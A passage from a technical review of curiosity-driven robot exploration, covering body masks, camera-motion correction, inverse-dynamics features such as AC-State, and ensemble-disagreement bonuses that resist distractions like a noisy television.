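| Change only, policy alone | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| ALAN | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Mendonca and colleagues remark that LEXA gathered data to correct its model's errors about the arm, because the arm filled much of the image. This was their interpretation of the runs, and they did not test it separately, for example by calculating how much of LEXA's uncertainty lay on the arm's pixels.

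The table cannot show how much the mask contributes either, because ALAN also rewards change directly and uses a policy trained on its most eventful attempts, which LEXA does not. Testing ALAN without the mask, or LEXA with one, would isolate the mask's effect. The ten trials are two stored attempts repeated five times each, so they are less informative than ten separate attempts would be. The difference between 8 and 9 on the top shelf means little, but LEXA's zeros on three objects are harder to attribute to chance.

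ALAN's mask covers only the robot's own body, so it would not protect the robot from a television in the kitchen. The picture on the screen would differ from the first frame at nearly every step, and the robot would keep receiving the reward for change. The threshold removes faint camera grain, but the change from a lamp that brightens half the room could exceed it.

### Computing the mask from the joints

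A robot can also find its own pixels without a trained segmentation model. Hu and colleagues used the joint readings to pose a 3D model of the arm, then projected it into the image using the camera's known position. This works for any pose and any background, as long as the calibration is right.

They used the mask to split the planner's cost, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal:

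cost = λ · (robot's distance from its goal pose) + (difference in the remaining pixels)

With λ = 0, only the scene counts. A designer could split a curiosity bonus the same way, into λ times the error on the arm plus the error on everything else. In the knife example, λ = 0.1 would reduce the arm's contribution from 49 to about 5 and leave the knife's at 20.

In a simulated test with perfect predictions and goal images that did not show the robot, the split cost succeeded in 95 of 100 pushing tasks and the ordinary pixel cost in 16. The researchers then trained a forward model on one real arm, a WidowX200, and used it on a Franka, which was not in the training data. With the mask in both the model and the cost, the Franka pushed objects to within 5 cm of their goals in 22 of 30 trials. With the pixel cost it never succeeded, and it tended to pull its arm back to the base, because an arm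 in view made the image differ from the goal. The method helped much less when the robot stayed the same. On the simulated arm that supplied the training data, the full method succeeded in 92 of 100 pushes and the ordinary one in 86.

These results show that the arm can distort an image-based objective badly enough to stop a real robot from touching anything. The tasks had goals, though, so the results don't show how a curious robot would behave. The distortion led the planner to retract the arm, whereas a prediction-error bonus would reward keeping it in view.

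Removing the robot's body from the calculation also removes whatever the body covers. Hu and colleagues warn that a planner could lower its cost by hiding the object behind the gripper, although they did not see this happen. Adding a second camera raised success in a simulated pick-and-place task from 8 to 14 out of 20. A curious robot gets no bonus for a hidden object, so a single camera may miss the moment of contact, when the most informative movement happens.

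### Separate codes for robot and scene

Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, moved the separation into the network that compresses the image. Their method, SEAR, splits the compressed code in two. One half must reproduce the robot's mask and the other half the full image. Training minimises

L = L_critic + c₁ · L_image + c₂ · L_mask

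where L_critic is the usual loss for estimating future reward, and c₁ and c₂ set the weight of the two reconstructions. In simulation, SEAR learned as well as or better than earlier methods on most of 18 tasks with five kinds of robot. All of these tasks had ordinary task rewards.

SEAR would need a change before it could filter a curiosity bonus. The second half of the code reproduces the full image, including the arm, so a prediction error computed on that half would also include the arm. A designer could instead train that half to reproduce only the pixels outside the mask. Gmelin and colleagues leave exploration and real robots to future work and note that the method has no advantage when the robot is out of view.

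### How accurate the mask must be

ALAN reports that its method is robust to some error in the change image but gives no figures. SEAR deliberately tested worse masks on two simulated tasks. One test relabelled robot pixels at random as background. The other shrank, enlarged and blurred the mask until it only roughly followed the robot's outline. Learning suffered little in either case.

Mask errors probably do more harm in a bonus than in SEAR. SEAR uses the mask only as a training target, so random mistakes can average out over many images. If a designer multiplies the prediction error by the mask, every missed pixel adds its error to the bonus at that step. In the knife example, a mask that misses 10% of the arm adds about 5 points to the bonus. If it misses roughly 42%, the arm contributes as much as the knife. If the mask instead labels the knife as part of the robot, the knife contributes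 nothing.

Masks on real images can be much worse than SEAR's simulated ones. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) studied self-models, which predict the shape of a robot's body from its joint angles, using published data and a small 3D-printed arm with four joints. A mask's score is the area it shares with the true mask divided by the area covered by at least one of the two, so a perfect mask scores 1. Against cluttered backgrounds, masks based on colour scored 0.15 to 0.25, while masks from a trained segmentation network scored 0.67 to 0.71.

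If missed and wrongly added pixels are equally common, a score of 0.70 means the mask misses about 18% of the arm. That would leave about 9 of the arm's 49 points in the bonus, less than half the knife's 20. A score of 0.15 means the mask misses about 74%, which would leave about 36 points, well above the knife's share. The trained masks would therefore make the knife the larger source of reward, but colour masks of this quality would fail to do so in a cluttered room.

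Rezvani and colleagues also added blur, random black and white pixels, or Gaussian noise to the images. The self-model's error in predicting the body's shape rose three- to fivefold, then returned almost to its original level after they applied a filter suited to each kind of noise. The mask depends on the same images, so the engineer still needs the camera repairs from the previous section.

Even a small error along the mask's outline can affect the bonus. Suppose the arm in the example is about 123 pixels long and the calculated mask sits one pixel too far to one side, which is about 8 mm when 128 pixels span a metre. A strip of about 123 arm pixels then stays visible. If the arm differs from the background by 0.4 in brightness, a comparison with an earlier image adds 123 × 0.4² ≈ 20 points, as much as the knife.

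Widening the mask by two pixels on each side would cover this error but also hide about 16 mm around the gripper. A comparison between images from different moments should leave out every pixel the robot covers in either image. Otherwise, the background counts as change each time a moving arm uncovers it.

### When the camera itself moves

A mask helps little when the camera is mounted on a head, a wrist or a vehicle, because every movement then changes the entire image. *Learning to See by Moving* (2015) points out that camera motion often dominates the motion in a video, and that a mobile robot already has information about its own motion. *iCub* (2021), an overview of the child-sized humanoid of that name, says that this motion makes objects harder to pick out, and that the robot can learn to predict the motion from joint speeds and inertial sensors.

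When a camera turns by a small angle of θ radians, points near the centre of the image shift by about F · θ pixels, where F is the focal length in pixels. A 128-pixel image that covers 60 degrees has an F of about 111, so a turn of one degree shifts the view by 1.9 pixels. Moving the camera sideways by a distance t shifts a point at distance Z by F · t/Z pixels. With the same camera, a movement of 10 mm shifts an object half a metre away by 2.2 pixels and a wall two metres away by 0.6. The robot can therefore calculate the shift from joint readings alone when the camera only turns, but for sideways movement it also needs to know how far away things are.

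*Multimodal Gaze Stabilization of a Humanoid Robot based on Reafferences* (2017) uses this kind of calculation to keep a humanoid's view steady. The forward model takes measured joint positions and speeds, which arrive almost without delay. Using motor commands instead would require controlling the joints by velocity, which doesn't suit every task.

Imprecise mechanics still make such predictions noisy. Vasco, Glover and colleagues (2017), in *Independent Motion Detection with Event-driven Cameras*, had a real iCub learn the relation instead. The robot moved its head in front of a static scene while a program recorded how corners in the image moved at each combination of joint speeds. From this it learned the expected velocity μ and its spread S, a covariance matrix. Later it measured how unusual a corner's velocity v was:

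d = √((v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ))

In one dimension, this is the difference from the expected speed divided by the standard deviation. If the model expects 10 pixels per second with a standard deviation of 2, a corner moving at 20 has a distance of 5. With a threshold of 4, which the researchers used in their examples, the program would attribute that corner to a separately moving object. When the threshold was strict enough that the program flagged no more than about 40% of the moving object's corners, about 90% of the corners it flagged were on that object.

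Dividing by the spread keeps imprecise head movements from looking surprising merely because they are imprecise. However, the moving object in these tests was a tea box in the robot's own hand, and the program correctly treated it as separate from the camera's motion. A robot with a moving head and a moving arm would therefore need both this correction and a mask.

Jin, Lessa and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-Explorer*, applied the idea to a surprise signal for an underwater robot. Joint or motor data are often unreliable underwater, so they estimated the camera's motion from the images by averaging the movement of all pixels into two numbers. A forward model predicted the next frame's features from these numbers and the features of the last 50 frames. At a fixed setting, the system raised 45.5% fewer false alarms with the motion input than without it.

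The gain was less clear in other comparisons. On a combined score for missed events and false alarms, the system reached 62.2%, compared with 46.4% without the motion input and 59.5% for simply measuring how much the features changed between frames. When human reviewers marked events without seeing any system's suggestions, all three methods found between 46% and 48% of them. Jin and colleagues worked with 178 minutes of recorded footage, so no robot used the signal to choose where to go. Their system also reacts to changes in lighting and camera exposure, which they count as events, though a curious robot should often ignore them.

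Estimating camera motion from the image can also fail when an object fills most of the view, because the object's movement can look like the camera's. Joint readings avoid this problem, which Vasco and colleagues give as a reason to use them. The problem matters for a robot that holds objects close to its camera.

### When the body is the right thing to explore

Developmental robotics, which models robot learning on that of infants, treats interest in one's own body as a necessary stage. *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) says that infants begin watching their hands at around two months, do it most in the third month, and largely stop by the fifth, by which time they have started reaching for things they see. On this view, infants learn how their movements look and feel by watching their hands, and they need that knowledge to reach. Masking the robot's body out of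 the bonus from the start would remove the reward for learning this.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated infant with 17,175 touch sensors, which they grouped into body regions. The first contact with each region earned the largest reward, and the reward for repeated contact shrank until it became a penalty. After 8 million steps, the infant had touched 32 of 34 body parts. ALAN's robot had at most 3,000 steps per object, so a physical arm would need a much faster method to explore this way.

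A second reward, for keeping both hands in view, produced less useful behaviour. The simulated infant held its left hand in front of its eyes about 99% of the time, waving it gently, and almost never looked at its right hand. The reward counted visible hands and added a little for moderate motion, so prediction error was not drawing the infant to noise. Still, designers of object-exploring robots want to prevent this behaviour, and it arose from a reward that, unlike the one for touch, did not fade with repetition.

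A robot can also learn the mask by exploring its own body first. Before training the hand-watching policy, Zarifis and colleagues had the infant move at random for 10,000 steps. A program tracked coloured shapes in view and identified a shape as a hand if its motion correlated with the joint readings. This required no labelled images or 3D model. However, the detector relied partly on colour, and colour masks did badly against clutter in tests by Rezvani and colleagues.

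A robot with a factory-built arm of known shape, working joint sensors and a calibrated camera has little to learn about its own body. If its job is to learn about objects in a few hundred attempts, the designer should mask the arm out of the bonus from the start. The joint readings should stay in the forward model's input, because the model needs them to predict how the arm will affect the objects.

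Exploring the body first is better when the manufacturer's description is missing or no longer accurate, as with a home-made arm, a soft gripper, a bent link or a new tool. The designer can start with a large weight λ on the body's prediction error, lower it once the robot predicts its own movements well in poses it did not train on, and raise it again after damage or a change of tool. A knife belongs to the scene while the robot is learning to use it, but it is better to treat it as part of the arm once the robot is exploring what the knife can cut.

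## Learning features that keep only what the robot controls

A mask over the arm leaves everything else in the bonus, including a television or lamp in the background. An inverse model, which learns to predict the robot's action from the observations before and after it, can filter these out without anyone labelling pixels. A flashing lamp doesn't help predict the action, so an encoding trained for this task can leave it out.

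### From guessing actions to a bonus

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built a curiosity bonus from learned features. The features were meant to include whatever the robot controls and whatever can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. Leaves moving in a breeze meet neither condition, so the features should exclude them.

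Their system has an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model, which all learn while the robot explores. Each step works as follows:

1. The encoder φ converts the image before the action, xₜ, and the image after it, xₜ₊₁, into two short lists of numbers.
2. The inverse model reads both lists and gives every possible action a probability.
3. Training adjusts the inverse model and the encoder together to reduce the inverse loss, −log P(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊₁)). This is small when the action the robot really took, aₜ, had a high probability.
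4. The forward model predicts φ(xₜ₊₁) from φ(xₜ) and aₜ, and its squared error, multiplied by a constant, is the bonus.

The inverse loss is needed because the encoder could otherwise minimize the forward model's error by turning every image into the same numbers. Prediction would then be perfect and the bonus would be zero. The inverse loss prevents this because the action can't be guessed from identical numbers. In their experiments, Pathak and colleagues weighted the inverse loss at 0.8 and the forward loss at 0.2, and the encoder reduced four grey frames of 42 by 42 pixels to 288 numbers.

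### Why a flashing lamp drops out

Suppose an arm moves left or right at random while a lamp flashes behind it. A model can infer the action from the arm's position before and after the move, so the inverse loss can fall to zero. A model given only the lamp can do no better than assign each direction a probability of ½, for a loss of −log ½ ≈ 0.69. Adding the lamp to the arm's position doesn't help, because the position alone can bring the loss to zero.

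Lamb and colleagues prove a general version. Let s be the part of the observation that matters for control and e the exogenous part, which the robot's actions neither affect nor depend on. A prime marks the value after the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a. Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(e′ | e) · π(a | s) / Σ_b [P(s′ | s, b) · P(e′ | e) · π(b | s)]

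The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. The lamp's factor, P(e′ | e), is the same for every action, so it cancels:

P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_b [P(s′ | s, b) · π(b | s)]

The best possible guess therefore never depends on the lamp, even if the lamp follows a complicated pattern over time.

However, the calculation assumes that the policy ignores the lamp too. Suppose the arm rests against its left stop, so that "left" and "stay" produce the same image. If the policy picks between them with equal probability, the loss is 0.69. If it picks "left" 80% of the time when the lamp is on and "stay" 80% of the time when it is off, knowing the lamp's state cuts the loss to 0.50, so training would make the encoder keep that information.

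A curious robot could easily develop such a habit. In the 2017 system, the policy's own network read the whole image, including the noise. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) compares features learned from data collected by policies that depend on noise to different degrees, and concludes that even the multi-step method described below cannot learn noise-free features if the policy responds to the noise. Choosing actions from the filtered features instead of the image avoids this once the filter works, but early in training the features still contain noise.

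A second weakness is that the inverse loss doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping information about the lamp. An untrained network passes on a little of everything in the image, and some of this may remain after training. If a lamp that switches at random shifts one feature by 0.2, it permanently adds 0.01 to the average squared error. If the forward loss also trains the encoder, it weakly discourages such leaks.

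### A test with white noise

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tested their filter in a simulated nine-room maze. They replaced a fixed 40% of every image with white noise and gave a reward only at a goal about 270 steps away. The agent with inverse-dynamics features scored perfectly. An agent given a bonus based on pixel prediction did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

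The noise covered the same part of every view, so it could not draw the agent towards any particular place. It more likely hurt the pixel agent by making the rest of the bonus hard to detect. The experiment therefore shows that the features can remove noise from an image, but it did not test whether they stop an agent from seeking out a television.

The following year, Burda and colleagues compared these features with those of an untrained random network. Agents driven only by curiosity outscored random play in 75% of Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features and in 70% when they used random ones. Unlike random features, learned features change during training, so the same event can produce a different bonus a day later.

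### Places that a one-step inverse model confuses

An encoder can guess every action correctly and still lose track of where the robot is. Lamb and colleagues use six positions in a ring as an example. One action moves the robot forward to the next position, and the other moves it back. Suppose the encoder gives opposite positions the same code: A for positions 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6. The inverse model then meets these cases:

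| Code before | Code after | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | forward |
| B | C | forward |
| C | A | forward |
| B | A | back |
| C | B | back |
| A | C | back |

Each pair of codes occurs with only one action, so the inverse model is always right and its loss is zero. Separating the opposite positions would not lower the loss, and a robot that has mastered positions 1 to 3 gets hardly any bonus for exploring 4 to 6.

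Guessing actions over a longer gap can expose the error. If the robot has a third action, "stay", and chooses among the three at random, the one-step loss can still be zero, because only "stay" leaves the code unchanged. But suppose the inverse model has to guess the first of two actions. From position 2, the robot can reach position 1 by going back and staying, in either order, or position 4 by going forward twice. If positions 1 and 4 have separate codes, the first action is certain for position 4 and equally likely to be "back" or "stay" for position 1. If they share a code, all three actions are equally likely. The average loss over these cases is 1.10 with the shared code and 0.46 with separate codes, so training now separates the positions.

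The "stay" action is essential here. Without it, every move switches the robot between odd and even positions, so it can never reach both 1 and 4 from the same start in the same number of moves. A longer gap would then make no difference.

### The multi-step objective and its bottleneck

The method of Lamb and colleagues, AC-State, applies this idea to gaps of many lengths. It draws a gap k at random between 1 and a maximum K and minimises

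−log P(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ); k)

The inverse model predicts only the first of the k actions. This prediction is often uncertain because many routes lead to the same place, but it still depends on where the robot ended up.

An encoder that copied the entire image, including the television, would achieve the lowest possible loss. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder that reaches this loss with the fewest different codes. Searching for it directly is impractical, so the researchers limit the information in two ways. First, they add random noise to the encoder's output and penalise the information it carries about the image. Then they replace the output with the nearest entry in a learned table of codes, which is called vector quantisation. These two steps form the bottleneck, which favours encoders that discard the lamp.

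The table needs enough codes to represent the robot's states. In a simulated maze with 68 true positions, the learned map had an error of 25.4% with 50 codes, 4.4% with 70 and none with 80. An engineer who doesn't know how many states a robot has should therefore choose too many codes rather than too few.

A finite set of codes also makes novelty easy to measure, because the robot can count how often it has seen each one. In the same maze, the agent chose rarely seen codes as goals and planned routes to them. A third of random actions would have sent it back to the start, and the image also showed eight other agents moving in neighbouring mazes. The agent reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps. It reached only 20 with codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images so that it can rebuild them.

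### A robot arm in front of a television

In 2022, Lamb and colleagues also tested AC-State on a real arm with six joints. The arm moved its hand at a constant height between nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with virtual walls between some of them. Its actions were forward, backward, left and right, and the detailed description also includes a "stay" action. After each move, a camera in front of the arm took a picture, which the researchers reduced to 256 by 256 pixels.

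The arm chose its actions at random for six hours and produced about 14,000 samples. A large screen behind it played a looped video at double speed. There were also a colour-changing lamp, flashing streamer lights, four drinking-bird toys and people moving around. For the last half hour, the researchers moved or removed some of these distractions.

Five encoders were trained on the pictures. State accuracy is how often a separate network could identify the arm's true position from an encoder's output, called its code. Random guessing would score 11%. Dynamics error is the difference between the moves predicted from the code and the true moves on the grid.

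| Encoder | What it learns to do | State accuracy | Dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | rebuild the image | 20.82% | 82.2% |
| Forward generative | predict the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive | match related images | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse | guess the last action | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | guess the first of up to K actions | 99.83% | 0.52% |

The autoencoder probably did badly because the screen and lights changed far more pixels than the arm did. To see what each code contained, the researchers trained another network to rebuild the picture from it. The pictures rebuilt from AC-State's code showed the arm in the right place, with the screen and lamp left blank.

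The one-step inverse model removed the background about as well as AC-State. Its errors came from confusing three positions in the middle row of the grid, as the theory predicts. Moving forward or backward from any of them leads to another row, so the model can predict the action without distinguishing the three. Its accuracy was higher than the roughly 78% that complete confusion would produce, so its encoding must have kept some information about which position was which. With longer gaps between observations, the sideways moves needed to reach each position distinguish the three.

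Both inverse models discarded a real television, which is encouraging for the noisy-TV problem even with the simpler method. The benefit of using multiple steps was a more complete record of the arm.

### Limits of the arm experiment

The arm moved at random, without a curiosity bonus, so the data met the condition that actions not depend on the television. A curious policy might break that condition. The experiment also doesn't show how large a prediction error these features would have produced, or whether a robot rewarded for that error would have explored well.

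The setting also removed much of a robot's usual noise. The arm stopped at the centre of a cell before each picture, and its camera did not move. The researchers recalibrated the arm's position after every 500 moves, or roughly every 13 minutes, to correct drift. If each relative move adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, the position error after 500 moves has a standard deviation of √500 × 0.5 ≈ 11 mm. Without recalibration, the arm could end up closer to the wrong cell than to the intended one.

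The experiment also had only nine positions for its 14,000 samples, or over 1,500 pictures per position. Adding one block that could occupy any of nine places would raise the number of combinations to 81, and collecting as many pictures of each would take 54 hours instead of six. An encoder may learn some combinations from others, but Lamb and colleagues describe arms with many joints and scenes with several objects as infeasible for the finite codes in their theory.

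### How far the proof applies

The proof that AC-State finds the right code has a list of conditions:

- The controllable part of the world has a finite number of states, and each action has exactly one result in each state.
- The robot can get from any state to any other within D moves. This rules out irreversible events such as a broken object.
- The background changes independently of the robot's actions, and the policy ignores it.
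- Each observation shows the full state. A single picture of a moving arm fails this condition because it doesn't show the arm's speed.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the theory. First, Lamb and colleagues had claimed that a maximum gap of D steps is enough. To separate two confused states, the gap must be long enough for both to be reachable from some starting point in the same number of moves, which can take up to 2D² + D steps. For D = 4, the maximum distance on a three-by-three grid without walls, the bound is 36. Second, if the states alternate in a fixed cycle, as in the ring without "stay", there may be no gap long enough.

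ACDF remedies this by also training the encoder through a forward model that predicts the next code. In a simulated maze with cyclic movement, ACDF learned a usable code in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in 1 of 20. Both succeeded in every run in the ordinary maze.

The correction matters less for a typical arm. Levine and colleagues note that D steps are enough if the robot can remain in at least one state. The arm in the 2022 experiment could stay still or press against a virtual wall, and most arms can hold still on command. The correction would matter more for a vehicle that can't stop. ACDF may still be worth using on an arm, because the forward loss also reduced the data needed in small simulated examples.

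Imprecise motors violate the condition that each action has exactly one result. The code still leaves out the lamp, because the calculation in which the lamp cancels uses only the probability of each result, so it also works for a gripper that slips. But the code is no longer guaranteed to separate every pair of different states. Levine and colleagues mention a 2023 method that allows random results, but that line of work treats each time step separately, which is awkward for a robot that runs without resets.

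### The arm stays and objects may disappear

Inverse-dynamics features are designed to keep the robot's own body, so they do not replace a mask. If the arm has only nine positions, a forward model could soon learn to predict its code, and the bonus for moving it would fade. But the robot could keep earning a bonus for moving an arm with seven continuously moving joints.

The encoder may drop a block from the features if the robot has never touched it, because the block doesn't help the inverse model infer past actions. If it does, then when the robot first bumps into the block, the image changes but the features hardly do, and the robot gets little or no bonus for the discovery. Burda and colleagues raise a related concern that the features may omit important things the agent cannot affect immediately.

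A one-step inverse model may gain nothing from tracking the block, even when the arm pushes it, because the arm's own movement already reveals the action. The block becomes useful over several steps. If the arm pushes the block to the right and then returns, the arm's position is the same as if it had stayed still, but the block has moved. An inverse model that predicts the first of two actions can use the block's position to tell these cases apart.

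The benefit may still be too small if such pushes are rare. Suppose seeing the block reduces the loss by 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely actions, in one sample out of a hundred. The average loss then falls by only about 0.007. If the bottleneck's penalty for storing the block's position is larger than that, training would drop the position from the features. The designer could start with a weak bottleneck, or first collect data in which the arm touches objects often, for example with the hand placement that ALAN used.

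Even the ideal code leaves out some things people care about. Lamb and colleagues count the position and weight of a movable block as part of what the robot controls, but not its colour. A robot that has to fetch the red block would need to get the colour from somewhere else.

### Randomness that the robot causes

Action-triggered noise gets through the filter, as it did in Hou and colleagues' test with a simulated car. If a robot can change television channels with a remote control, the inverse model can recognise that action by comparing the pictures before and after. Because the encoder processes one observation at a time, it has to record which channel is on, or at least enough for the inverse model to detect a change. The forward model must then predict the next channel, which it cannot do.

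The size of the remaining bonus is easy to work out if each code has its own feature, equal to 1 when the code is present and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the probability that the action leads to code i. The best prediction is the list of these probabilities, and its expected squared error is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

For ten equally likely channels, this error is 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9. For a move that succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the hand where it was, it is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095. For a move that always works, it is zero. A robot rewarded for this error would prefer the remote control to any move it can master, and would prefer unreliable moves to reliable ones.

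Coarse codes can absorb small motor errors. If the cells are 100 mm wide and the arm misses their centres by 3 mm, the code does not change and the error adds nothing to the bonus. But if the arm stops near the border between two cells, a tiny error can change the code, and a policy that seeks prediction error could learn to stop there. The 2022 experiment avoided this by always aiming for the centres.

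### Continuous movement and recent variants

Several papers from 2026 use inverse models without dividing the world into a finite list of states. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a one-step inverse model on continuous states and actions. It states that the AC-State theory does not cover its method, because the controllable part of the state may change randomly and the number of codes is not limited by a bottleneck. The nearest supporting theory it identifies covers a simple linear model of imitation learning. Engineers who use these continuous features therefore have to rely on tests instead of a theoretical guarantee.

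*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses the inverse loss to divide the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports greater robustness than with the standard inverse loss. The method is for world models in general, but it could suit a curious robot. The robot could compute its bonus on the controllable part alone, while its forward model receives both parts. The uncontrollable part might include a block the robot has not yet moved. If the block starts to respond to the robot, training would have to shift the block's features into the controllable part.

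*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) changes the guessing task so that the inverse model must reconstruct all H actions in a stretch of H steps from the features at its start and end. The loss is the average squared error over those actions. This is meant to preserve unstable directions, in which small differences grow with time, as when a balanced pole begins to tip. A robot needs this information to control the pole. But it could cause problems in a curiosity bonus, because differences that grow quickly are hard to predict, so an object that tumbles after every push would keep producing a bonus.

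## Rewarding disagreement among several forward models

Inverse-dynamics features can filter out noise from a lamp in the background, but they keep randomness that the robot causes, such as a slipping grasp or a television with a remote control. In 2019, Pathak and colleagues proposed a bonus that fades for both kinds of noise. The robot trains several forward models and gets a reward for actions whose outcomes the models predict differently. This ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Models with little data about a situation tend to make different predictions, which converge as data accumulates.

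The idea comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. A method from 1992 called query by committee trains several classifiers and selects the examples they disagree on for labeling. A curious robot similarly chooses actions whose outcomes its forward models disagree about, but it has to move to observe those outcomes.

### From five predictions to a bonus

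The method repeats these steps while the robot explores:

1. A fixed network converts the camera image into features, xₜ. On their real robot, Pathak and colleagues used ResNet-18, a network trained beforehand on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. The policy picks an action, aₜ. The robot carries it out and stores the features before and after it.
3. Five forward models, which started from different random weights, train on the stored data. Each gets its own sample, drawn with replacement, so some interactions appear twice and others are missing.
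4. The bonus is the variance of the five predictions.
5. Training adjusts the policy to favour actions with a larger bonus.

Written out for k models, the bonus is

r(xₜ, aₜ) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. The next observation does not appear in this formula. The robot can therefore calculate the bonus before it moves, and an unlucky camera reading affects the bonus only through later training.

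The bonus has to use the variance of the models' predictions. Pathak and colleagues also tried the variance of the prediction errors, which worked much worse in video games. If the true value is 0.5 and two models predict 0.3 and 0.7, both are wrong by 0.2, so the variance of their errors is zero and this version gives no bonus, although the predictions are far apart.

### Why the bonus for noise fades

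A model trained on squared error learns the average outcome. Suppose an action has a random outcome with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has seen n independent samples of it. Each model then predicts the average of its samples, and such an average varies around μ with variance σ²/n. The models therefore disagree by about σ²/n, which approaches zero as all of them converge to the same mean. The error of a single model is σ² + σ²/n, which never falls below σ². For an outcome variance of 0.04:

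| Samples of the situation | Disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0404 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.04004 |

On a robot, the models draw their samples from the same stored data, so the samples are not independent. This makes the expected variance of the resampled averages σ²(n − 1)/n², or 0.0036 instead of 0.004 at ten samples. Dividing by k instead of k − 1 when calculating the variance across k models lowers the measured value further, by a fifth with five models, but neither correction changes how the bonus fades.

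A fading bonus is especially useful when the robot also has a task. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that persists can bias the policy away from the best solution. If a task gives 0.01 points per step and a flickering patch gives a prediction-error bonus of 0.04, the robot will prefer the patch forever. A disagreement bonus would fall below the task reward once the robot had seen the patch more than four times.

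### Noise still attracts a robot early on

A robot can rarely collect 100 samples of every situation. Suppose the models disagree by 0.003 about an object that the robot could still learn to predict. A noisy situation with variance 0.04 gives a larger bonus until the robot has sampled it 14 times. If the room has 50 such situations and the models learn each one separately, the robot could spend 700 interactions on noise before it returns to the object. The real arm described below made the same number of interactions before its test.

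Hou and colleagues make the same objection to uncertainty-based bonuses in general. They argue that such bonuses eventually let an agent leave a noisy TV, but that noise dominates early exploration and wastes many samples.

Even after the bonus for a noisy view has become small, it can still be larger than the bonuses for quiet views. Suppose there is one flickering patch with variance 0.04 and 20 quiet views with variance 0.0004 each. A robot that always looks where disagreement is largest ends up equalising σ²/n, the variance divided by the number of looks, across all the views, so it samples each in proportion to its variance. After 600 looks, it has looked at the patch 500 times and at each quiet view five times, and disagreement is 0.00008 everywhere. A prediction-error bonus would do worse, because the robot would eventually look only at the patch, but spending 83% of its time there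 is still a poor result.

This calculation ignores the models' initial uncertainty about the quiet views, which would draw the robot to them at first. It also assumes that learning about one view doesn't help with another. If the models generalise well, a robot needs far fewer samples per situation. Even then, disagreement probably won't remove the effect of noise within a few hundred interactions, and the camera and motor repairs described earlier are still worthwhile because they reduce σ² itself.

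Measuring disagreement with only a few models adds noise. For a single feature with normally distributed predictions, a variance measured from five models has a standard deviation of about 70% of the true variance. A true disagreement of 0.004 will often be measured as low as 0.001 or as high as 0.007. Averaging over many features helps, provided their errors are not all related.

### Improving the policy through the models

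When the reward is prediction error, it depends on how the real world responds to an action. The robot has no formula for that response, so it cannot calculate how a slightly different action would have changed the reward. It has to try many actions and reinforce the ones that scored well. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of this kind, gives very noisy estimates of how to change the policy and needs a lot of data.

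Disagreement depends only on the forward models, and these are neural networks whose derivatives a computer can calculate. The derivative of the bonus with respect to the action is

∂r/∂a = (2/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) · ∂fᵢ/∂a

Training backpropagates this derivative to the policy's weights. Each update therefore uses the direction in which to change the action, whereas REINFORCE uses only a score for the sampled action.

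For example, suppose five models predict that a push of length a moves a block by 0.8a, 0.9a, a, 1.1a and 1.2a. The variance of these predictions is 0.02a², and its derivative with respect to a is 0.04a. For a push of 5 cm, the bonus is 0.5 cm² and increases at a rate of 0.2 cm² per extra centimetre. The policy should therefore push further, and the robot can compute this derivative without moving its arm.

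The example also shows that larger movements can earn more reward simply because their effects are larger. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, describe a similar bias for prediction error on simulated robot arms. They corrected it by comparing each error with the error a second network predicted for that situation and action. A designer who rewards disagreement could limit the length of movements or subtract a penalty for effort.

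Many robot actions are choices from a list, which have no derivative. For these, Pathak and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which selects one action but calculates the derivative as if the choice were continuous. To look several steps ahead, the models would have to predict from their own predictions, and errors would build up, so the 2019 experiments with this form of training covered only short horizons.

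### Simulated tests with randomness

Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement on three kinds of randomness in simulation. The first test used the handwritten digits described earlier. Unlike prediction error, disagreement fell almost to zero for the 1s, which lead to random digits, as well as for the 0s.

The second was a maze with a television whose channel the agent could change. Agents received the curiosity bonus and a reward for reaching a fixed goal. Disagreement and prediction error worked about equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better when it was present. The result supports the main claim for disagreement, at least in a simulation with plenty of data.

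The third test used Atari games with randomly repeated actions, often called sticky actions. At each step, the game carried out either the action the agent had chosen or the previous one, with equal probability. If the two actions would move some feature to positions a distance d apart, the variance of its position is d²/4. An agent can avoid this noise by repeating the same action and increase it by switching between very different ones, so a prediction-error bonus rewards it for switching. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods in these games, although in Pong it started slightly more slowly than prediction error in random features.

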